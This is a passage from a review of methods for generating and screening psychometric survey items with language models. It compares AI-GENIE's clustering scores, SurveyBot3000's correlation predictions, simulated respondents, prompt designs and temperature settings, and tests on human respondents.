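If four items are written for "organised" and four for "prudent", the entropy of the intended grouping is 1 bit, because a random item is equally likely to come from either facet. If the network puts one "prudent" item with the "organised" ones, the clusters contain five and three items, and their entropy, H(Y), is 0.954 bits. The joint entropy is 1.406 bits, calculated from the four "organised" items and one "prudent" item in the larger cluster and the three "prudent" items in the smaller one. Mutual information is therefore 1 + 0.954 − 1.406 = 0.549 bits (calculated before rounding), and NMI is (2 × 0.549) / (1 + 0.954) = 0.56. Misplacing one of the eight items has lowered NMI from 1 to 0.56.

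The same eight items can produce some odder results:

| Clusters found | NMI |
|---|---|
| The two facets exactly | 1.00 |
| Each facet split into two pairs | 0.67 |
| One item in the wrong cluster | 0.56 |
| Eight clusters of one item each | 0.50 |
| One item from each facet swapped | 0.19 |

Putting eight items in eight separate clusters is useless to a researcher, yet it scores almost as high on normalized mutual information (NMI) as a grouping with a single mistake. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* shows mathematically that NMI has this bias, and that it is worst when an algorithm finds more clusters than exist. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues therefore also calculated two measures that correct for chance agreement. These mostly tracked NMI closely, but for Llama 3 they were about ten points (out of 100) lower than NMI at two of the three temperatures.

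NMI can also be high just because the facets differ in vocabulary, and no correction for chance fixes this. The facet labels come from the prompt, which also largely determines the words in the items. If a prompt leads the model to put "plan" in every "organised" item and "careful" in every "prudent" one, the clusters will match the facets very well, but people who answer the items may not distinguish between the facets at all.

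### How well AI-GENIE's results hold up

Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues first tested the pipeline on 7,500 pools of about 60 items each, written by five models for the Big Five traits. NMI rose in every condition. Averaged over traits, it rose by 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the model and its temperature. With GPT-4o at its default temperature, NMI went from 0.83 to 0.94. Conscientiousness was the hardest trait both before and after filtering.

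The pipeline's selection steps produce some of this gain. It chooses between the full embeddings and a reduced version with most of the numbers set to zero, using whichever gives the higher NMI. It then removes the items whose cluster assignments are least stable. These steps will nearly always make a pool of items look tidier, so the rise in NMI is weak evidence that the remaining items measure anything better than the discarded ones.

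The human data are more informative. Each of the five models wrote a Big Five questionnaire, AI-GENIE filtered it, and a nationally representative US sample of about 1,000 people answered it (4,964 people in all). Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues then looked for clusters in the answers and compared these clusters with the intended traits and with the clusters AI-GENIE had found in the text of the items.

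| Model that wrote the items | Items | NMI of answers with intended traits | NMI of answers with text clusters | Redundancies found in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 5 |
| Mixtral | 32 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 4 |

These are good results. All five sets of answers formed five clusters, and at most two items per questionnaire ended up under the wrong trait. Some of these errors mattered, such as two of Llama 3's five openness items joining neuroticism. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues say that three questionnaires fully matched the text clusters, but their results show two. Answers to the third, Gemma 2's, matched the intended traits, so they followed the theory more closely than the embeddings did.

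The test on human data was easier than AI-GENIE's test on text. AI-GENIE uses NMI to measure whether items fall into the facets within a trait, such as "organised" and "prudent". The human data show only whether items fall into the five broad traits, and an item would have to be very poor to fall under extraversion instead of conscientiousness. Nobody answered an unfiltered questionnaire, so the study can't show that the filter helped. Thirty-five items picked at random from GPT-4o's pool might have done just as well. Every questionnaire also still contained redundant pairs of items that the text analysis had missed.

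The Big Five are also a favourable case for any method based on language. Hommel and Arslan explain in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text* that psychologists first arrived at these traits by having people rate themselves on common adjectives and analysing which ratings went together. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues tested a newer construct, anxiety about AI, only in simulations, and no respondents took the resulting scales. In those simulations, the average NMI after filtering was between 0.88 and 1.00 for the construct's four parts.

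Kopka and colleagues used AI-GENIE to build a scale of trust in health advice from AI and tested it on 385 people in the United Kingdom. Its ten items had an alpha of 0.95, and its scores correlated more strongly with people's reliance on the advice than scores on an established scale of trust in automation did. Experts and lay people had also reviewed the items before the test, so the result is evidence for the whole procedure and not for the text analysis in particular.

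Researchers can try the pipeline with *AIGENIE*, a free R package. Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino (2026) released a new version in September 2026. The package can also filter items written by people.

### Predicting how people will answer

AI-GENIE uses the similarity in meaning between items in place of the correlation between people's answers to them. Hommel and Arslan tried to predict the correlations directly, and found two problems with an ordinary embedding model. First, it rated opposites about as similar as synonyms. For example, "I am the life of the party" had a similarity of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background". Second, its scores were affected by words that have nothing to do with the trait. "I often feel blue" was almost as close to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" as to "I feel that my life lacks direction".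 AI-GENIE's embedding model is different but also general-purpose, so it may well make similar mistakes.

Hommel and Arslan retrained the model in two stages and named the result SurveyBot3000. They first used about 570,000 pairs of sentences to teach the model to give contradictory pairs a negative similarity. They then trained it on 74,339 pairs of survey items for which they knew the correlation between people's answers. The model can now predict this correlation for two new items, and researchers can easily use these predictions to calculate an expected alpha for a whole scale.

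They then ran a preregistered test with 246 items from a wide range of published scales. They posted the predictions for pairs of items before collecting any answers, but didn't post those for whole scales because of a misunderstanding between the two of them. Their preregistered rules for excluding careless respondents were far too strict and would have left 136 of the 470 participants. They loosened the rules and kept 387, which made almost no difference to the accuracy of the predictions for pairs of items.

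Accuracy here means the correlation between predicted and observed values. For the 30,135 pairs of items it was 0.59, compared with 0.33 for the model before retraining. For correlations between whole scales it was 0.84, since errors in single items partly cancel out. It was also 0.84 for reliability, but that figure includes 200 scales that Hommel and Arslan made from randomly chosen items. They added these because nearly all published scales have decent reliability, which leaves little variation to predict. For the 57 real scales alone, accuracy was 0.64, which is the more relevant figure for a developer choosing between two sensible scales.

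The predicted correlation between two items was typically off by 0.17, and by more in the middle of the range. If the model predicts 0.30, the true correlation could easily be 0.10 or 0.50. About one in five positive predictions had the wrong sign, but a person reading the items can usually correct this. Hommel and Arslan estimate that a positive predicted correlation between two scales is about as precise as one from a pilot study with 20 people. Such a prediction is useful because it requires no participants, but few researchers would publish a scale based on it.

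Accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.75 for items from occupational psychology but only 0.34 for items on attitudes. Trust in a local council is an attitude, so predictions for the items in the earlier example would probably be among the less accurate. Hommel and Arslan point out that attitude items tend to correlate weakly with one another, which leaves less variation to predict. They also note that the typical size of the errors was not unusual.

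A researcher could use SurveyBot3000 to compare prompts by calculating an expected alpha for each prompt's pool of items. But paraphrased items raise expected alpha, just as they raise alpha, so the prompt that produced more repetitive items could score higher. Hommel and Arslan recommend the tool for finding out "where to look", and say researchers should always follow it up with data from people.

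### Simulated respondents

Researchers can also have a language model answer the items as if it were a person. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) explores this as a way to make scale development affordable for more researchers and tests how well simulated answers reproduce the factor structures of questionnaires.

Lim and colleagues designed their simulation around the common problem that the same trait doesn't always lead to the same answer to an item. An extravert might disagree with "I like attending social events" because they already have plenty of friends. Lim and colleagues call such a circumstance a mediator, and look for items that still reflect the trait across many different mediators.

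GPT-4.1 wrote the mediators. One for conscientiousness was "I like roles that allow for flexibility and undefined duties." Each of 500 virtual respondents was a prompt to a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini. The prompt described the person as highly valuing the trait, gave a few everyday details about them and included one mediator. The model then answered every new item and every item of an established questionnaire twice, with the answer options in opposite orders. An item did well if answers to it correlated with answers to the established items for the same trait.

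To test whether this picked good items, Lim and colleagues gave the same items to people, an average of about 77 per survey. The table shows how strongly the chosen items correlated with the established trait scores in these people's answers.

| How the items were chosen | Big Five | Schwartz's basic values | Character strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| A model rated each item directly | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
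| Virtual respondents without mediators | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Virtual respondents with mediators, best version | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Best possible choice, using the human answers | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The simulation clearly beat chance, but its advantage over asking a model to rate the items directly was much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.03. Even that may be an overestimate, because the best way of writing mediators was not the same for all three questionnaires and could be identified only from the human answers. The version that did best on the Big Five and on character strengths did slightly worse than direct rating on Schwartz's values.

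The established items scored considerably higher than the chosen ones on two of the questionnaires (0.61 for Schwartz's values and 0.77 for character strengths). Part of that gap arises because each established item counts towards the trait score it is compared with, and these two questionnaires have only four items per trait. Four unrelated items with equal variances would each correlate at 0.5 with their total.

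Unlike a human sample, these virtual respondents are all high on the trait and differ only in their mediators and personal details. When Lim and colleagues varied the trait level, as it would vary among real people, the simulation got worse at choosing items. They say they don't claim to reproduce the psychology of answering a survey. So the method may help rank items, but there is no reason to expect its averages or alphas to match those of real respondents.

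Demographic detail didn't bring the simulation closer to people either. In one version, Lim and colleagues replaced the mediators with the actual sex, age, country, occupation, income, education, class and religion of their human participants. The items selected this way were worse than a random selection on the Big Five (0.52 against 0.55), but somewhat better on the other two questionnaires. Lim and colleagues connect this with Petrov and colleagues, who had found that models struggled to relate demographic characteristics to psychological traits, and that simulated answers based on simple personas failed to meet psychometric criteria.

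Adding more virtual respondents is unlikely to correct these faults, although going from 50 to 500 did improve the choice of items. All the answers come from one model, so if it misreads an item, it will tend to do so for every respondent. A simulation with 5,000 respondents would then give very narrow confidence intervals around the same mistake.

Correlating the simulated answers also requires an established questionnaire, which someone writing items for a new construct doesn't have. For famous constructs, Han and colleagues showed that current models have learned the published items well, so a model's consistent answers to old and new items may reflect what it learned about the questionnaire in training.

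Researchers can also use simulated answers to improve the prompt, as Mburu and colleagues (2025) do in a procedure they call Synthetic Question-Response Analysis. This seems reasonable for catching questions that are confusing or that produce the same answer every time. But if a researcher keeps revising the prompt until the simulated answers look right, the prompt becomes better suited to the simulator, and people may answer the items differently.

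### Does similar wording mean the same attribute?

All the text-based methods work because the wording of items predicts how people's answers correlate. Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, measured this using public data from nearly 40,000 people who answered a 42-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, and about a million who answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They used the embedding model from AI-GENIE to measure how similar each pair of items was in meaning, then compared that similarity with the correlation between people's answers to the two items. The two measures correlated at 0.74 for the first questionnaire and at 0.69 within the Big Five traits. A larger embedding model reached 0.77 on the first questionnaire. For 95% of the items in that questionnaire, the item with the most strongly correlated answers was among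 the three closest in meaning according to the larger model.

Both questionnaires are well known and probably influenced the models' training. Because all the items describe distress, there are also few negative correlations for the models to get wrong. Hommel and Arslan's much lower figures for untrained embeddings, on more varied items, suggest that the relationship is weaker in general. It is still strong enough to raise the possibility that the structure of the answers, which a program can predict without data from respondents, comes from the language and not from the people.

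Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, thinks the wording of items often affects what a scale measures, and calls this problem a semantic confound. Different constructs may seem related because their items use similar words, the same sentence may mean different things to a depressed person and to someone who is well, and scores may reflect familiarity with which words usually go together. As a rough guide, Liu suggests treating a scale with suspicion if a language model can reproduce 80% or more of the variance in its responses. One of Liu's examples is a widely used questionnaire on avoiding one's own emotions, with items such as "I'm afraid of my feelings". Its scores correlate highly with other questionnaires about distress but only modestly with measures of behavior.

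This criticism goes too far if it is applied to questionnaires in general. Predicting that two items will correlate is different from predicting who will agree with them. A researcher can't tell from the text of "I keep my work organized" whether a particular respondent does. Items about the same behaviour also ought to have similar meanings. If people's answers to "I meet deadlines reliably" and "I hand in work on time" did not correlate, the researcher would suspect careless respondents before doubting the trait. Liu accepts that items necessarily have meanings and that predictability alone doesn't make a scale invalid. Liu's complaint is about scales that offer nothing beyond predictable correlations.

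The objection is much stronger against checks that use only text, because they assess only the wording of items. In the example of trust in a local council, a model can easily use different words for capability, honesty and concern for residents. AI-GENIE would then find three distinct clusters and report an NMI close to 1, even if residents' answers reflected only their opinion of the ruling party. People can also respond differently to two items that look alike. Text-only checks also can't detect items that almost everyone agrees with, such as some of the egalitarianism items that GPT-2 wrote.

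Some users of these methods see the absence of people as an advantage. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) describes AI-GENIE as avoiding the noise in human data, such as fatigue, misinterpretation and the wish to give a socially acceptable answer. It also mentions a case in which the text of items on musical development predicted three dimensions, in line with what other researchers had found in people's answers. Avoiding fatigue is useful, but if respondents misinterpret an item or feel pressure to agree with it, the item has a fault that the developer needs to know about.

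These checks are easier to defend as a way to screen items than as a way to validate a scale. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues take this position in their main paper, where they limit their claims to internal structure. In their tutorial they go further, saying that structural validity established without respondents can be equivalent to that found with human data. So far, the Big Five results support that claim for little beyond broad traits and well-known items.

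Most of these tools are good enough for screening. Researchers can identify near-duplicates without any responses, and deleting one of a pair loses little. Removing unstable items is riskier, because respondents will probably expose a bad item that the filter keeps, but nobody will ever find out if it discards a good one. A simple safeguard would be to add a few randomly chosen discarded items to the first questionnaire that people answer.

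The defence that these checks only screen items before people answer them doesn't apply to studies that compare prompts by normalized mutual information (NMI) or by the number of items that survive, because those studies don't go on to collect answers that could correct the result. The prompt that scores best has produced items that are more varied in wording and easier to sort by meaning. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the same prompt would do best when judged by people's answers.

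## Choosing a prompting technique, a model and a temperature

Two researchers can start from the same construct and facets and still get very different item pools, because they may use different prompts, models or temperatures. One might send only bare instructions, while the other adds example items or tells the model to act as a psychometrician. Two experiments published in 2026 varied these choices systematically, but neither had people answer the items. A 2025 dissertation compared fewer options but did collect answers.

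### Six prompts for the same traits

Russell-Lasalandra and Golino compared six prompt designs on the Big Five. They combined each design with four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B) and three temperatures (0.5, 1 and 1.5). They ran every combination 100 times for each trait, producing at least 36,000 pools of 60 or more items.

The basic prompt named the trait and its four facets and asked for exactly two first-person sentences per facet. The other five designs built on it.

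| Design | Additions to the basic prompt |
|---|---|
| Expanded | A request for concise, novel, "psychometrically robust" items that cover the facets broadly |
| Few-shot | The expanded text, plus ten items from a published Big Five questionnaire as models of quality and structure, with an instruction not to reuse their content |
| Persona | The expanded text, plus the role of an expert psychometrician and test developer |
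| Persona + few-shot | The expanded text, the role and the ten examples |
| Persona + few-shot + adaptive | All of the above, plus a running list of the items the model had already written for the trait and an instruction not to repeat or rephrase them |

Russell-Lasalandra and Golino say the expanded design includes a definition of the construct, but the wording they print doesn't contain one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of including a definition.

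Each request produced only about eight items, so filling a pool took 8 to 15 requests. The first five designs started every request afresh, and only the adaptive design showed the model what it had already written.

AI-GENIE then removed near-duplicates and unstable items from each pool. From GPT-5.1's pools it removed an average of 35.9 redundant items under the basic prompt and 2.3 under the adaptive prompt. At the lowest temperature, the basic prompt led to 41 removals, about two-thirds of the pool. The adaptive prompt also greatly reduced removals with GPT-4o (from 23.1 to 2.7) and GPT-OSS-120B (from 30.6 to 5.1), but reduced them less with GPT-OSS-20B (from 17.1 to 8.0). The other prompt designs had small and inconsistent effects, and some made the items more repetitive.

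As a result, the pools kept far more items. GPT-5.1's kept 56 or 57 under the adaptive design, compared with 16 to 29 under the basic one. The final match between clusters and facets also improved. The table gives this match as normalised mutual information (NMI), multiplied by 100 and averaged over traits and temperatures.

| Design | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
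| Basic | 91.39 | 91.97 | 94.67 | 91.94 |
| Expanded | 93.20 | 94.50 | 95.31 | 91.52 |
| Persona | 92.48 | 94.59 | 95.08 | 91.89 |
| Few-shot | 91.78 | 91.08 | 95.12 | 91.15 |
| Persona + few-shot | 90.70 | 91.35 | 95.53 | 90.72 |
| Persona + few-shot + adaptive | 90.42 | 97.96 | 97.02 | 92.46 |

### How much of the gain comes from expertise

The designs in the last two rows differ only in the list, so comparing them isolates its effect. For GPT-5.1, the list added 6.6 points. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino never tested the list without the persona and the examples, but these contributed so little that a plain prompt with a list might work just as well.

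Adding the persona to the expanded prompt improved GPT-5.1's result by 0.1 points. That isn't surprising, since telling a model that it is an expert psychometrician gives it no information about extraversion. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino cite work by Zheng and colleagues that also found inconsistent benefits from personas. The vague requests in the expanded prompt improved the result by 2.5 points over the basic prompt.

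The examples lowered GPT-5.1's score by 3.4 points compared with the expanded prompt, to slightly below its score with the basic prompt. The experiment doesn't establish why, but one possible reason is that all ten examples begin with "I am someone who". If the model copied that opening, items from different facets would have had more words in common, and their embeddings would have been harder to separate. Another possible reason is that the examples covered all five traits, so only two of the ten concerned the trait in question. GPT-OSS-120B's score hardly changed with the examples, so they may not lower every model's score.

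The most useful addition to the prompt was a list of earlier items. Adding it requires no knowledge of personality, since a short program can compile the list and paste it into the next request. Assigning the model a professional role and including items written by professionals achieved almost nothing, although both appear to add expertise.

These results don't show that expertise is unimportant, because every design received the same four facets for each trait, with a quota for each facet. Choosing the facets is probably the most important thing an expert does in a prompt. The experiment tested only what else is worth adding once the facets are chosen.

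All the outcomes also come from the text of the items. The list forbids rephrasing and AI-GENIE counts rephrasings, so the fall in redundancy mainly confirms that the models followed the instruction. The rise in NMI is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the extra items are good. After fifty items on conscientiousness, a model that isn't allowed to repeat itself could well start writing items like "I label the cables behind my television" (an invented example). That item is clearly about being organised and unlike any of the others, so it would probably survive the filter, even though it would be a poor question for most people.

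Some of the advantage also depends on how the researchers sent their requests. When someone asks for "eight more items" in an ordinary chat, the earlier items are still in the conversation and the model can draw on them, so an explicit list may add less than it did in the experiment.

### Temperature can replace the list or spoil it

Temperature changes the probabilities from which the software draws each word. If a word has probability pᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is:

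pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose only three words can follow "I always": "finish" with a probability of 0.60, "plan" with 0.30 and "check" with 0.10. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 1.5 they become 0.52, 0.33 and 0.16. "Check" is about seven times as likely at 1.5 as at 0.5. A model given the same request a dozen times will repeat itself much more at 0.5 than at 1.5.

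The final NMI scores of the two proprietary models show how this interacts with the prompt.

| Temperature | GPT-5.1, basic | GPT-5.1, adaptive | GPT-4o, basic | GPT-4o, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.37 | 98.20 | 86.39 | 93.00 |
| 1 | 92.55 | 97.99 | 93.49 | 92.42 |
| 1.5 | 95.99 | 97.70 | 94.28 | 85.84 |

Under the basic prompt, raising GPT-5.1's temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 added 8.6 points, most of the gain that the list produced at 0.5. At 1.5, the persona prompt without a list scored 97.37, almost as high as the adaptive design. A high temperature would therefore work nearly as well for a researcher who wants a short scale and cares only about this score. The list's more dependable benefit is that more items survive.

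At a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4o scored 8.4 points lower with the list than with the basic prompt. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino treat this as a peculiarity of the model. Plausibly, the list rules out the obvious sentences while the high temperature favours unlikely words, and together they push the items away from their facets. Reading a sample of the items would help test this explanation, but the study involved no human review.

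They also conclude that adaptive prompting helps more capable models more. Four models are too few to settle this, since they differ in age, size and training. The two open models make the fairest comparison because they belong to the same family. Adaptive prompting raised the larger model's score by 2.4 points over the basic prompt and the smaller model's by 0.5, which fits the conclusion.

### Scoring questions by their form

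Fuchs, Haensch and Weber (2026), in *AI for Survey Design*, had models write complete survey questions with answer options, rather than short statements for a personality scale. They used three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and the open model GPT-oss-20B) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The questions covered work, living conditions, national politics and recent politics.

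The study compared three prompting strategies. The zero-shot prompt gave instructions only, the role prompt assigned the model a persona, and the chain-of-thought prompt had it work through intermediate steps before writing the question. There was one item for each combination of five models, three strategies, four domains and 15 concepts, which made 900 items, of which only 612 were valid.

Fuchs and colleagues scored them with the Survey Quality Predictor, a free online tool. *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions* (Felderer, Repke and colleagues, 2026) describes its current version. The tool is based on experiments in which the same people answer questions on several topics, each in several formats. If someone's answers on one topic agree across formats, they probably reflect an opinion. The format is affecting the answers if those on different topics resemble one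 another only when they share a format.

These experiments split the variance of the answers into three parts: the attribute, the method of asking and random error. Reliability is the share that is not random error. Validity, in the narrow sense used here, is the attribute's share of what remains, and overall quality is the product of the two:

quality = reliability × validity

For example, suppose 72% of the variance comes from the attribute, 8% from the method and 20% from random error. Reliability is then 0.80, validity is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, and quality is 0.72.

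Running such an experiment for every new question would be too expensive, so the tool predicts the result. Felderer and colleagues trained it on about 6,200 attitude questions, using 55 characteristics of each. These include the topic, the number of answer options, whether the options have labels, the number of words and syllables, and whether an interviewer reads the question aloud. The tool uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On questions held back from training, the typical error was about 0.07 for both reliability and validity.

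The tool's worst errors are on bad questions, several of which it rated far too highly. Comparisons between prompts may therefore overrate a prompt that occasionally produces a terrible question.

In their poster, *LLMs generate survey questions with quality comparable to those used in practice*, Fuchs and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompts produced questions with the highest predicted quality. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the larger LLaMA model achieved similar quality, although LLaMA's results varied more. They conclude that prompting matters more than the model or its size, but this holds only for models that can do the task, because GPT-oss-20B and the smaller LLaMA model failed to produce valid results.

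The strategies differed most visibly in how often they produced introductory text, which appeared in 90% of items from chain-of-thought prompts, 33% from role prompts and 12% from zero-shot prompts. Felderer and colleagues found that all the characteristics of introductions were among the least important features for predicting scores, which suggests that introductions don't explain the better scores. They found that the number of answer options and the order of their labels mattered much more. They also warn against any causal reading, so a researcher shouldn't expect to improve a question by copying features that high-scoring ones share.

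The study has only one item per combination, so it can't separate a strategy's effect on a particular concept from chance, though averages over many concepts are more reliable. The 288 missing items are a bigger problem, because if one strategy lost more of its difficult topics than another, its average would look better for that reason alone. A language model also helped code each question's characteristics, and any mistakes it made would affect the scores.

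### Why these results don't produce one ranking

A chain-of-thought prompt with a list of earlier items may work well, but neither experiment tested that combination. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino had no chain-of-thought condition, and Fuchs and colleagues had no examples and no list.

Their scores also measure different things, and no formula converts a gain on one measure into a gain on the other. NMI and redundancy depend on how the items in a pool relate to one another, while the Survey Quality Predictor scores each question by itself. Sixty copies of one well-built question would each get a good score from the Survey Quality Predictor, but AI-GENIE would remove nearly all of them. A varied pool of double-barrelled statements could have an excellent NMI.

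GPT-oss-20B's performance depended heavily on the task. It failed in the question-writing experiment, but its Big Five pools reached an average NMI of about 92. Writing eight short sentences about a famous trait is easier than writing a complete question with suitable answer options.

Neither measure assesses whether an item measures the right construct, which is what most researchers would want to know first. Felderer and colleagues state that their tool has no semantic understanding and can't assess this. A well-built question about satisfaction with services could score highly even if the researcher wanted to measure trust in the council. NMI uses the meaning of items, but only to sort them among facets someone has already chosen.

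### What happened when people answered

Paul (2025), in *Prompt Engineering in Scale Development*, compared three kinds of prompt for writing items with ChatGPT, using GPT-4. The items covered twelve facets of job satisfaction, commitment to one's organisation, and fairness at work. All the prompts named the facets. One added nothing else, another added example items from established scales, and the third added definitions with an explanation of how to use them. Each prompt produced three items per facet, and Paul used the model's first output without editing it.

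Eighty-three employed adults with no special training rated how well the items matched the definitions of the constructs. Another 346 people then answered all three versions of each scale, along with established human-written scales. In the table, the match with the definition is the average rating as a share of the maximum. The fit index (CFI) measures how well the planned facets account for the correlations between answers, and values of 0.95 or more count as good. Paul calculated it from 196 of the respondents.

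| Measure and construct | Facet names only | With examples | With definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with definition: satisfaction | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Match with definition: commitment | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Match with definition: fairness | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Fit of planned facets: satisfaction | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Fit of planned facets: commitment | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Fit of planned facets: fairness | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
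| Correlation with established scale: satisfaction | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with established scale: commitment | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with established scale: fairness | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The prompt with definitions scored best or tied for best on the first two measures, and the prompt with examples mostly scored lowest. Examples also lowered GPT-5.1's score. However, the prompt with definitions had an advantage in the ratings because the judges also used definitions to assess the items. By the usual guidelines, a match below 0.84 is weak, and only one of the nine scales did better than that.

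The examples also affected the grammar of the items. All the example items on fairness were questions, and so were all the items the model wrote from them. For commitment, the same prompt produced "The values of this organization deeply resonate with my personal values" twice, once for emotional attachment and once for a sense of obligation. Repeating an item under two facets makes them harder to tell apart, which probably explains part of the poor fit. Giving the model a list of earlier items might have prevented the repetition.

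The differences had almost no effect on people's scores. For each construct, scores from the three prompts had correlations between 0.92 and 0.96. The scales' reliabilities were in the same range, so the correlations could hardly have been higher.

Paul generated each scale only once, so the prompts might rank differently in another run. The constructs are also standard in occupational psychology, and a model can probably infer them from the facet names alone. Still, these are answers from people, and they suggest that for familiar constructs the prompting technique affects the neatness of a scale more than it affects who scores high or low.

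### Newer models and their missing settings

Newer models have replaced all the ones in these experiments. The most recent model tested, GPT-5.1, dates from November 2025, and OpenAI has since released several successors, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison of six designs on the newer models.

Some newer models don't let the user choose a temperature. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano accept only the default of 1, and that the documentation for Kimi K2.5 lists its temperature as fixed. The researchers had requested 0.5 throughout, using a service that doesn't report which temperature it applied. Anyone who sends requests through such a service could publish a temperature that the model never used.

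With these models, the adjustable setting is often how much the model reasons before it answers. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) varied this "reasoning effort" for GPT-5 and temperature for older models. The models judged the difficulty of test questions, which is a different task from writing survey items. Temperature had no consistent effect across models and prompts. GPT-4.1 did better than the newer GPT-5.4 when neither was given examples, so the latest model isn't a safe default for every task.

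Reasoning models already work through intermediate steps before they reply, so a chain-of-thought instruction may help them less than it helped GPT-4o. This too needs testing.

Prompts don't always transfer between models. In *LLMs for survey pretesting*, which used models to look for flaws in survey questions, structured prompts that worked well on open models did poorly on the one proprietary model tested.

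Brooks used a newer open model, Qwen3.5-27B, alongside the older Gemma 3 27B. Both prompts in that study included a list of recent items, so it can't show whether the list still helps. It does show how much a comparison of prompts can depend on the embedding model used for scoring. Brooks screened the same items with five embedding models. Even the two that agreed most on overall similarity, both from the Qwen family, often kept different items. Under one network method, only 56.5% of the items that either model kept were kept by both.

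The effect of the embedding model also varied with the prompt. In a case Brooks picked out after seeing the results, Qwen wrote anxiety items from the AI-GENIE prompt, and 46 percentage points more of them survived with one embedding model than with another. With the fuller prompt, the gap was less than one point. Which prompt looks better depends on the measure. The fuller prompt's facets were more distinct, but under two of the embedding models its clusters initially matched the intended ones less well.

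Russell-Lasalandra and Golino used a single embedding model. The drop from 36 redundant items to two is so large that it would probably appear with other embeddings too, but the differences of one to three points between the other designs might not.

### What to vary and what to record

The list of earlier items is the first thing to try, because it is easy to add and had the largest effect. A sensible small experiment would run the expanded prompt on two models, with and without the list and with and without examples. Testing every combination would show whether the list works without the examples. The researcher can also add a second temperature if the models allow it.

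Each condition needs several complete runs. With a running list, one strange early item can influence everything that follows, so sixty items from one run aren't sixty independent results. Brooks therefore treated the whole sequence of requests as the unit of analysis.

It also helps to screen the pools with a second embedding model and count the surviving items in each facet. An overall score can rise even while some facets lose all their items. With one of Brooks's embedding models, the stricter network method removed all twenty items from 119 of 1,596 facets.

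| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Full text of every prompt, including any role and examples | Small additions moved GPT-5.1's NMI by two or three points |
| Number of requests, and which earlier items each one included | The list had the largest effect on repetition |
| Exact model version and date of use | Providers update their models, which can change how repetitive they are |
| Temperature requested, whether the model accepted it, and reasoning effort | Some models ignore or refuse the setting |
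| Every item generated, with the reason for any rejection | Fuchs and colleagues lost almost a third of their items |
| Embedding model, network method and cut-offs | Brooks found that changing the embedding model changed which items survived |

Before looking at any results, researchers should choose the measure they will use to compare prompts, because the best prompt can depend on the measure. To find out what expertise adds, they also need to compare a prompt that contains an expert's facets with one that lets the model choose its own.

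## Expert review of generated items

Whichever prompt a researcher chooses, someone has to read the items, because software can remove near-duplicates but won't detect that an item asks about the wrong council. Expert review is often the first time anyone except the prompt's author sees the items. By then a program may already have discarded half of them, so the reviewers' verdict also depends on which items the program kept.

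### What reviewers judge

*Development and Evaluation of the Content and Face Validity* describes a questionnaire on mpox for health workers. Ten experts rated each item on its clarity, its necessity, its relevance to the construct, and how well it represented the construct. An item can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, in a scale of trust in the district council, "I am satisfied with my local services" is clear but irrelevant. "The council keeps its promises" and "The council does what it has promised" are both relevant, but the scale needs only one of them.

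Coverage is harder to rate item by item because it is a property of the whole set. Twelve items on a council's honesty could all get top ratings even if the scale has no items on the council's capability. Reviewers therefore need to see the full list and answer a separate question about what is missing.

Reviewers also need to know about the people who will answer the survey. A psychometrician might approve "The council answers my emails promptly" without knowing that most older residents of the district telephone instead. A domain expert is more likely to spot this problem, while a psychometrician is more likely to notice that "promptly" means different things to different people.

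Ratings alone don't show why an item failed. *Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)* (2026) describes a scale for university teachers, for which researchers went through 43 items with four experts in recorded interviews. When an expert rated an item low on relevance, they discussed whether to move it to another construct or remove it. When an expert thought an item was unnecessary, the researchers asked whether to revise it, merge it with a related one or delete it.

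Reviewers who are told which facet an item is supposed to measure can easily find a reason why it fits. Sorting unlabelled items into facets is a harder test, and reviewers who did this would be more likely to catch the item about thinking before acting that a model had labelled "disciplined" in Brooks's study.

### Turning judgements into a number

Lawshe's content validity ratio, from 1975, summarises how many experts consider an item essential. Each expert calls the item essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If n of the N experts who respond choose "essential", the ratio is:

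CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

If eight of ten experts call an item essential, its content validity ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6. The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do.

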